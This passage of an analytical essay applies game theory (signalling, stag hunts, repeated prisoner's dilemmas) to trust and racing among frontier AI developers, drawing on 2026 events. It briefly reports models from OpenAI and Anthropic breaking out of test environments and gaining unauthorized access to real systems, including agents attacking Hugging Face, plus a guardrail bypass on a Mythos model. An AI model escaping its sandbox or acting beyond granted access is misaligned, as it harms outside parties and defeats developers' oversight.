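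*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) examines why people cooperate more after talking. Pairs of students in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once. When they chose before meeting, 21% cooperated, and a silent ten-second meeting hardly changed this. After two minutes of conversation, 43% cooperated if promises were forbidden and 77% if the conversation was unrestricted. The paper attributes about three quarters of the total increase to people recognizing whether their partner was the cooperative type, and the rest to the commitment that a promise creates.

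### From students to companies

Two findings seem likely to apply to AI developers. Promises can be informative even when nobody can enforce them or see whether the promiser keeps them, and a promise about one's own conduct is worth more than an appeal to others. If a rival's promise were as reliable as the Californian students' promises (79%), it would just exceed the 71% trust threshold from the earlier stag hunt. If each of four rivals independently had a 79% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four would do so is only 39%.

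Companies are likely to do worse than that. The students earned about $16 each and could gain only $4 by cheating. They decided within the hour, before anything had changed. A company's promise may have to last for years, and the people who made it may have left by the time keeping it hurts the business. The guilt or pride that keeps individuals honest is also weaker when lawyers draft the promise, a chief executive announces it and an engineering team on a deadline has to keep it. Companies also make most of their promises in writing, which was the weaker form in Balliet's review.

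The leaders of these companies know each other, and several have worked together. The industry's history gives little reason to think this helps them recognize a cooperative partner, although if two minutes of conversation help strangers do so, years of shared work ought to help far more.

### Companies founded on distrust

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began partly because their founders did not trust an existing developer. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit over OpenAI's mission.

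By September 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company and had begun to doubt one another. Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, in another message made public through the lawsuit. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI, although they had set up OpenAI to avoid an AGI dictatorship. He asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and complained that Altman's stated reasons had changed. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to staying. He left the board in early 2018. Musk says the others used the promise of a nonprofit to get his money. OpenAI says Musk agreed that it needed a for-profit arm, and left after failing to get control of it.

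Anthropic came out of OpenAI. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that its leaders were so concerned with safety that they broke away. Dario Amodei gave a more qualified explanation to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. He said he had not objected to commercialization as such, or to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, but that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. OpenAI parted from the group on friendly terms. In December 2020 it announced that Amodei had always shared its goal of responsible AI, and that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Six years later, Anthropic is one of the two leading sellers of AI models.

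Musk registered xAI in March 2023. About two weeks later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In April he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to be politically correct and that he would build one that sought the truth. OpenAI has since argued in court that Musk attacks it to benefit his own company.

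These founders knew far more about one another than outside competitors usually do. They had talked for years, often in private, and professed much the same goal. They still could not tell whether a colleague wanted power, money or a good outcome for humanity. Each time distrust led to a new company, the race gained a competitor. Judging by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, that will make the race more dangerous even if every founder was sincere.

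### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was closer to AGI, and to assist it instead. OpenAI said it was concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

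This is more definite than most statements of values because it gives a probability and a period. But nobody can observe that probability, and OpenAI would presumably estimate it itself. The words "might be" also mean that the trigger is only an example. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves room for dispute about when a project is close. It doesn't say what help OpenAI would give, or what would happen if OpenAI were nearly as close itself. That last omission matters a good deal in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic have been replacing each other at the top of the rankings within weeks. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, which gives it a lasting reason not to step aside.

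In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of values, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) reported that the document does not mention stepping aside, under a heading that said OpenAI would no longer do so. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a much smaller concession than ceasing to compete and helping the leading developer.

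Euronews's heading still goes beyond the evidence. The new principles do not withdraw the old promise, and OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, so a rival cannot tell whether the promise is in force. Altman promises in the new document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he does not explain why it leaves out the old promise. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that, under the principle of adaptability, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course. A company can reasonably revise its views in such an unpredictable field, but a competitor can place little reliance on a promise that the company may revise at will.

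OpenAI has revised its mission statement too. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the 2024 version deleted almost everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The missing word is weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions, since its Charter still has a section on long-term safety and its 2026 principles refer to preventing catastrophic harm. The edits are better evidence of how easily a company can change its stated values.

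### Warnings that look like tactics

A developer that discovers a real danger may want to warn its rivals, but they will be as suspicious of the warning as of any other statement. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies two competing labs. Each has a private system for detecting risks and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a lab suspects that its rival is exaggerating the risk to slow it down, it will not act on the evidence.

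A small calculation shows how much this suspicion can matter. Suppose that B puts the chance of a serious danger at 20%. B is sure that A would warn it of a real danger, but thinks there is a 50% chance that A would issue the same warning if there were none. After hearing the warning, B should raise its estimate to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

If B thought the chance of a false alarm was only 10%, the same warning would raise its estimate to 0.71.

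According to the ICML paper, a developer's warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to verifying the evidence for itself. This is probably because the rival could soon discover any exaggeration. A developer can safely exaggerate to a rival that is nowhere near being able to check, and a rival that has already checked doesn't need the warning. Warnings should therefore be more credible between the leading developers, which have models of similar ability and can run similar tests. A company a year behind, or a government without its own laboratory, has much less reason to believe them.

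The paper also finds that a lab can damage its own credibility by disclosing results selectively. If a lab publishes only the three most alarming results out of a thousand tests, a rival that suspects selection will discount all three, even if each one is genuine. The rival may also discount the lab's next warning.

The model also produces a "hysteresis trap". (Hysteresis means that a system tends to stay in its existing state after conditions have changed.) Labs that fear losing their place in the race will act only at a very high level of risk, so even compelling warnings fail to trigger a coordinated response. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a different reason for pessimism. It considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that everybody can see, so nobody has to take a rival's word for it. Afterwards, the players expect more harm from a catastrophe, but as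 long as the winner takes everything, they are under the same pressure to deploy first. If each believes that it is more likely than its rival to keep the technology under control, the warning shot speeds up the race. In that model, a disaster helps only if it leads to new liabilities or a different division of the winnings.

So a listener may reject a warning because they doubt the speaker, or may believe it and carry on anyway. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a reason for carrying on that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave in September 2026: the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. Better evidence of danger would not answer that objection unless it also changed expectations about what China would do.

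### The charge that warnings are good for business

Critics of the industry often begin with its financial interests. Axios observed that AI labs have spent years warning that their technology could become extraordinarily dangerous, while their business has grown enormously. When the heads of four leading American developers endorsed a possible slowdown that September, critics objected immediately. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has repeatedly called the push for oversight "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. According to Olson, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

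A subtler version of the charge accepts that the speaker is sincere. The technology investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei surely meant what he wrote in proposing new rules, but that the rules would be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also credits Amodei, but not Altman or Musk, with sincerity. But he argues that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, for example by requiring the whole industry to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He expects the company to revise the proposals if they ever get in its way. He would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

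Baker's point can also be used to defend companies that propose safety rules. A company that sincerely worries about safety will adopt precautions early, and will then want rules that make its competitors bear the same costs. A cynical company with the same precautions would ask for the same rules, so the proposal is poor evidence of good intentions, but its profitability does not show bad faith either. Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

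The critics have interests of their own. Olson's list of those who distrust new rules includes advocates of cheaper open-weight models and executives worried about competition. If profit discredits Amodei's warnings, it must also discredit reassurances from people who would lose money in a slowdown.

Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling, as it would be in a stag hunt. But a developer can also go wrong by taking sincere people at their word, because a company with a sincere chief executive may still choose profit over caution when the two conflict. Karpf thinks Anthropic has already faced that choice. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for a slowdown, and in Karpf's view Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

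## When costly conduct shows good intentions

Karpf judged Amodei by what Anthropic was unwilling to give up. Economists use a similar test when they call an act a costly signal, meaning that a developer with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating it. A rival who sees such an act has reason to think better of the company. Even a very expensive act fails this test if a developer with bad intentions would be willing to do the same.

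### What makes an act hard to imitate

The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose that some workers produce 2 units and others only 1, and that employers cannot tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful, but a course of length y takes effort worth y/2 from an able worker and y from a less able one. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has finished a course of length 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. Taking the course leaves an able worker with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without it, but would leave a less able worker with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Only able workers take the course, so employers are right to treat it as a sign of ability. Any length between 1 and 2 would work. If the course took the same effort from everyone, either both kinds of worker would take it or neither would.

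This condition is hard for AI companies to meet. In the earlier stag hunt, a cautious company gets 10 if both companies are careful and 0 if both rush. A racing company has the same payoffs, except that it gets 12 by rushing against a careful rival. If both companies will rush unless some gesture persuades the rival to be careful, persuasion is worth 10 to the cautious company and 12 to the racing one. When the gesture costs them the same, the racing company is willing to spend more on it, so a large gift to charity is weak evidence that a company is cautious.

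Delaying a launch may show good intentions better. A company that needed most of the delay for safety tests anyway might lose only 8 by waiting, while a company that cares only about its lead might lose 14. If the trust gained is worth more than 8 but less than 14, only the cautious company would benefit from waiting.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied this reasoning to hostile states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). A state that wants peace can reassure its rival by doing something an aggressive state would not risk. If the gesture is too small, an aggressor will make it too and exploit the trust later. If it is too large, a peaceful state that still fears its rival will not dare to make it. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a missile treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more weapons than the United States. He also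 withdrew from Afghanistan and announced in 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. Such gestures are harder for AI companies when leads last only weeks, because a company that delays long enough to convince a rival could fall behind.

### Costs paid now and penalties paid later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their own hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely because a leader who cannot back down may have to fight.

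Sunk costs can show what kind of company a developer is, but they don't change what it will gain by rushing next year. A penalty for breaking a commitment does change that, and a large enough one could make even a racing company careful if it trusted its rival. A sincere company also loses little by agreeing to a penalty, because it expects never to pay it. But somebody has to detect the breach and collect the penalty.

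### How far one act should change a rival's mind

Suppose that company A thinks B is equally likely to be cautious or racing. B then does something that cautious companies do 80% of the time and racing companies 20% of the time. A should raise its estimate that B is cautious to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

If the act also pays commercially, racing companies might do it 70% of the time. The estimate then rises only to

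(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53

B may have given up exactly as much in both cases. B would need eleven independent acts of the weaker kind to raise the estimate to 0.80. An act that the law requires leaves the estimate at 0.50, because both kinds of company would perform it.

If B had the chance to make the stronger gesture and didn't, A should lower its estimate to 0.20.

A rival judging a real case therefore needs to know what the company gave up, whether a racing company would have done the same, and whether a government or the market forced the act.

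### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. At first it gave access only to selected organizations that could use the model to repair such flaws. Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt that June, said one could see the restriction as marketing hype or as appropriate caution, and suspected the truth lay somewhere in between. About two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails, to the general public, but it still limited the newest version of Mythos to companies it had vetted.

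Anthropic gave up public sales of its best model for those two months, when a rival could have overtaken it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much it lost, partly because they cannot tell how many more customers it had the computing power to serve. A company intent on winning the race would also have had reasons to hold the model back. If criminals had used the model to attack banks or hospitals, the company would have faced lawsuits and angry governments. Claiming that a model is too dangerous to sell is also strong advertising for its abilities.

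In June, Amodei used Mythos Preview in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as his main evidence that governments should be able to block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's. This counts against the marketing explanation, because a company that wanted only publicity would have had less reason to invite such a power. But the power would also apply to Anthropic's competitors. On balance, the restricted release is probably closer to the 0.53 case than to the 0.80 one.

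On June 12 Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the Trump administration had placed export controls on them. According to Masnick, someone had found a way around the guardrails, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. Any company would have had to comply, so the shutdown isn't evidence of good or bad intentions.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

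Anthropic's quarrel with the US Defense Department is better evidence, because the government was pushing the company to be less restrictive. 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026) ("From Leaving OpenAI to Refusing the Pentagon, Four Sides of Anthropic") reports that Anthropic asked the department to promise in writing not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department refused and threatened to list Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic did not give way and lost a $200 million contract.

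The contract was worth only about 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which 虎嗅网 puts at $9 billion. The threatened listing was far more serious because it could drive away any customer that also wanted to work for the department. Some of Anthropic's investors thought the conflict was dangerous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) ("The Eccentric Other Side of Anthropic's Founder"), a Chinese translation of a report in The Information, describes their complaints that Amodei would not take advice from experienced technology executives even on threats of this size. A federal court granted Anthropic an injunction in March 2026, but the company could not have counted on that when it refused.

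OpenAI's conduct gives some idea of what another company would have done. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Critics accused it of taking advantage of a competitor's stand on principle. Altman replied that OpenAI's agreement protected the same two limits, and he publicly opposed treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. He later admitted that the hurried deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI revised the agreement's wording on surveillance.

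If the two companies' limits were equivalent, OpenAI showed that a developer could keep such limits without losing the business. If OpenAI agreed to weaker limits, Anthropic accepted a loss that its closest competitor would not. A third company could not easily tell which was true, because it would have had to compare the contracts and know how the department interpreted them.

Anthropic may also have gained from the dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive says many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He considers this part of a "race to the top" in which competitors copy good behavior. 虎嗅网 counts 44 people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and 9 who went the other way. Still, a racing company would probably not risk a blacklisting for its reputation among engineers.

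This is the strongest evidence of principle among Anthropic's acts, but it concerns how a customer may use a finished model. A company could refuse to help with surveillance and still rush the next model through its safety tests. So a rival learns less from the dispute about whether Anthropic would slow down for safety than a worried citizen learns about whether it would help with surveillance.

### Amodei's list of sacrifices

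In his November essay, Amodei claimed more broadly that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though it had also made many mistakes. In support, he linked to his October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces the reply and summarizes both sides. Besides the Mythos delay and the Pentagon dispute, Amodei's list includes the acts below. The last column gives a motive that a company with no interest in safety could have had for each act.

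| Act | Likely cost to Anthropic | Why a racing company might do it too |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI transparency law | Political hostility when AI regulation was unpopular | The law also binds competitors |
| Strict biological safeguards | Some legitimate research customers | An attack that investigators traced to its model could ruin it |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Lost sales | Chinese developers find it harder to learn from its models |
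| Supporting export controls | Friction with companies that want to sell to China | The controls hold back Chinese competitors |
| A 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | Money that shareholders could have kept | The gift improves its image without slowing it down |

None of these motives shows that Amodei was insincere, and he concedes that one could suspect an ulterior motive behind every item on the list. But the list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. If one act raises a rival's confidence from 0.50 to 0.53, eleven independent acts of that kind would raise it to 0.80. These acts are not independent, because a single commercial aim, to be known as the safe supplier, could explain most of them.

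Mowshowitz accepts that the acts were costly and doesn't think any of them were part of a scheme. But he says that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public could not see. He repeated the point in December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If he is right, rivals have a serious problem, because they would have to disregard the forced choices without knowing which ones they were.

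OpenAI makes similar claims. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that a pause in training and evaluating its top models had come "at a real competitive cost", but named no outside verifier. OpenAI also announced that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026. According to 虎嗅网, Altman said that a sale would be unwise while safety work was unfinished. The same article cites people who thought safety was a reason for Anthropic to proceed with its own share sale, because a public company must disclose more and accept more outside oversight. Both arguments are reasonable, but if a company can cite safety whether or not it sells shares, a rival can learn little from its choice about how much it cares about safety.

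### The case that Anthropic's conduct is mixed

Four of the nine items on Calvin's list concern the scale of Anthropic's business: a team designing its own chips, $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for a slowdown. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't help a rival that wants to know how fast Anthropic will move.

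Two more items concern Anthropic's safety policies. The company had dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control, and had added a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on its internal use of models. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. In Fearon's terms, he and Calvin are partly talking about different things. Most of Amodei's examples are sunk costs, which Anthropic has already paid. Calvin is complaining that Anthropic has untied its hands, and past sacrifices don't address that complaint, however large they were.

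Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the remaining three better. It had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration, and later walked this back. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place." And it had privately circulated a draft federal AI bill, which Politico published on October 16.

The draft bill did the most damage to Anthropic's credibility. In June Amodei had written that governments should be able to block dangerous models, and that Anthropic's proposals were first steps "to signal our seriousness." Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the main bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release. Hashim thought it read as though business interests had won. *What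 could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, more broadly accuses Anthropic's leaders of misleading people and lobbying to weaken or kill regulation. On SB 53, however, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one that passed.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered criticism of the draft in comments quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's published ideas as legal text, that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that its risk thresholds came from existing California law. He said the government would need a court's approval to block a model because such a power needs protection against abuse, but he agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody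 ever uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Cimino's account is plausible, and a company doesn't put everything it believes in a negotiating draft. But a rival should give extra weight to what a company does when it doesn't expect the public to see it. Anthropic wrote the June essay for the public and the draft for a few congressional offices. A company that was only pretending to be cautious would be more likely to stop pretending in the draft.

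### OpenAI publishes its training record

AI companies usually keep their models' pretraining loss secret. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of its training, so a lower number is better. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published this figure for a series of its models going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He hopes that developers will agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor their models well enough.

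The disclosure did give competitors useful information. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the 13 models in the record to calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A competitor could infer that OpenAI had found ways to get large gains from pretraining again, and might move its own staff and chips to pretraining. The independent researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the disclosure "great and rare transparency."

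No law required OpenAI to publish these figures, but a company racing its competitors might have published them anyway because they are flattering. They show rapid improvement, which could impress customers, investors and recruits. OpenAI also kept the methods behind its results private, and revealing those would have been a much greater sacrifice. Outsiders cannot check the numbers, since OpenAI measured them on its own private code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes OpenAI's admission that the amount of test data is small.

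Twelve days later Anthropic published its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said he was "responding in kind." This resembles the cycle of trust that Askell and colleagues describe. Anthropic's reply is weaker evidence of good intentions than OpenAI's release, because by then outsiders were publicly asking other companies to follow, and a company that was racing would have felt the same pressure. Calvin also suspected, though he said he had no private information, that Anthropic had already given such figures to the evaluation group METR and then redacted them from METR's public report.

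Neither company has given up the ability to race. Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining loss could push developers toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A developer could therefore keep to the limit and still make its models much more capable. The exchange is still a modest start, because it shows that each company will reveal something useful to a competitor if it expects an answer.

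### The missing case of Google DeepMind

A comparable act by Google DeepMind in 2026 is hard to find. Its leader, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the September call for a slowdown, but that was only a statement. At the end of November, Mowshowitz was still urging Google to publish its loss figures. The best-documented change at the company that year was aimed at competing rather than slowing down. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) reports that Google rearranged its AI leadership in August to recover the lead, which revived concerns about DeepMind's autonomy.

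The earlier arithmetic implies that a rival should think slightly worse of a company that had the chance to make a costly gesture and did not. That inference is weak here because Google had no contract dispute like Anthropic's in which to show good intentions, and a company can be careful in ways the press never reports.

An older example shows how caution and self-interest can coincide. Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it as a public chatbot. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, had told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a small startup because wrong answers would hurt its reputation more. A company with a profitable search engine to protect would have said the same whether or not it cared about safety. Two months later, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built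 on LaMDA.

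## Whether a good record predicts later conduct

Google was cautious with LaMDA until a competitor's chatbot succeeded, and nothing suggests that its leaders' values changed in those weeks. A company may have a careful record because it has a lasting disposition to be careful, or because caution was in any company's interest at the time. Game theorists have studied this difference using games in which the same players meet repeatedly.

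### How repetition sustains caution

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company gets 10 if both companies are careful, 12 if it alone is careless, and 0 if both are careless. Suppose the companies face this choice with every new model, and each is careful until the other is careless, then is careless forever after. Let w be the weight a company gives the next round compared with this one. This weight is low if the company is impatient or thinks there may be no next round.

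Being careful for ever is worth

10 + 10w + 10w² + … = 10 / (1 − w)

Rushing brings 12 now and nothing afterwards. Caution is at least as good if 10 / (1 − w) ≥ 12, or equivalently if w ≥ 1/6.

Caution is harder to sustain if cheating can stay hidden or brings a larger payoff. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, the cheater collects 12 four times, and caution lasts only if w⁴ is at least 1/6. In the last column of the table, each release has a 20% chance of being the last, so w cannot be higher than 0.8.

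| Reward for cheating | Lowest w that sustains caution | Can caution last if w is 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| 12, and the rival retaliates in the next round | 0.17 | Yes |
| 12 a round, and the rival notices after four rounds | 0.64 | Yes |
| 100, and the rival retaliates in the next round | 0.90 | No |

Both companies may rush from the start because neither trusts the other, even when caution can last. Suppose w is 0.5 and being careful alone brings −10. A company that starts out careful gets 20 in total if its rival does the same, and −10 if its rival always rushes. A company that always rushes gets 12 if its rival starts out careful, and 0 if its rival always rushes too. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, with a trust threshold of 10 / (8 + 10), or about 0.56. If w rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.10, so companies that expect a long future together need very little trust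 to start out careful.

### The last round

Cooperation can break down if both companies know which release will be the last. Suppose there will be exactly ten. In the tenth, neither company has any later cooperation to protect, so both rush. Since they will rush the tenth regardless of what happens in the ninth, they have no reason to be careful in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier release. Cooperation can survive if the last release is a stag hunt, in which a company prefers to be careful when it expects its rival to be careful. It can also survive if nobody knows which release will be the last.

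A company may behave well for a long time even if it knows that the end is coming. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed why in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). In their model, a chain store faces one potential competitor after another, each in a different town. It can start a price war against a newcomer, which costs it money, or share the market. If everyone knew that the store disliked price wars, it would share the market in the last town and, by the same backward reasoning, in every town. Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the store prefers price wars to sharing. An ordinary store then has reason to fight early on, so that later competitors can't be sure which kind of store it is. If a competitor would gain as much from a peaceful entry as it would lose in a price war, a 1% chance that the store prefers price wars is enough to keep competitors away until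 only six towns remain. Then they start to enter, and an ordinary store eventually stops fighting them.

A company can pretend to be careful for the same reason the chain store pretends to be fierce. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes how someone with hostile intentions can become credible by being reliable in small matters, then exploit that credibility in a large one.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how little a good record may reveal. With w at 0.8, being careful forever is worth 50, so when cheating would bring less than that, a racing company will be as careful as a cautious one. A rival that at first thought the company equally likely to be cautious or racing should still think so after twenty careful releases of this kind. It can reasonably expect the next release to be careful if the temptation is similar, but it has learned nothing about whether the company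 would be careful if cheating would bring 100.

Conduct under strong temptation, such as Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, is more informative. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic already had models of that class in February, which makes the delay about four months. He thinks the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Few developers have given up so much time, but the temptation would be far stronger for a developer with a decisive lead.

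### Whether AI has a last round

The case for a final stage depends on AI systems that can improve themselves. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that frontier companies are racing to build such systems, and that progress could go "from merely fast to uncontrollable" if they succeed. Suppose a company three months ahead of its rival builds a system that makes its research ten times faster. By the time the rival builds one too, the leader will have done 30 months' worth of research at the old pace. The rival is still three months behind, but the gap between their systems is ten times as large. Whether the lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do with it in those three months. METR's recent estimate that progress is accelerating makes this case stronger than it was a few years ago.

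In 2019, Askell and colleagues called the case for a definite endpoint to the race speculative, and noted that companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Much of the record since then fits the second description, with leaders replacing each other within weeks. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, about eight months after Anthropic had its first models of that class. An endless race can still produce a lasting winner, and Askell and colleagues cite research in which one company tends to become dominant. A company with a large lead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, but its rivals also have much less power to punish it.

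A company's conduct will depend on what its leaders believe about the end of the race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said staff there were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Amodei denies that this is Anthropic's strategy, and writes that a "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the same essay, though, he says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, so he thinks coming first matters, at least against China.

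The last-round problem also applies to companies with good intentions. A company that believes it alone would use a decisive technology well has a moral reason to stop cooperating when that technology is near. It would probably also know before its rivals that the last round had begun.

### Accidents and forgiveness

Rivals can mistake an accident for cheating. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In the worst incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, thinks Anthropic avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. The difference between the two companies'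 accident records is therefore an unreliable measure of how careful they are.

Permanent retaliation works badly when accidents are common. If an accident looks like cheating in 5% of rounds, cooperation has a 36% chance of surviving twenty rounds. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied milder rules by inviting researchers to enter computer programs in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It cooperates again as soon as the other player does, but two players using it can still get stuck retaliating against each other. If A rushes once by mistake, B rushes in the next round, A rushes in the round after that, and they keep alternating. Each company's payoff then alternates between 12 and −10, averaging 1 instead of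 10.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod tested two remedies. One is generosity, which means sometimes letting an apparent violation pass. The other is contrition, which means accepting punishment without retaliating after breaking the rule by mistake.

The greater the reward for cheating, the less often a company can forgive it. With w at 0.8 and a reward of 12, a 5% chance of permanent retaliation is enough to deter cheating, so companies can forgive it 95% of the time. If the reward is 40, the chance of retaliation has to be at least 75%. As the technology becomes more powerful and the reward for cheating grows, rivals can therefore forgive less often.

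After the summer's incidents, both companies paused some of their work and added safeguards, which looks something like contrition. Nolan adds that both were said to be working on more powerful models, and that OpenAI had begun training one on August 28. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the pauses covered the most important work.

### When the people change

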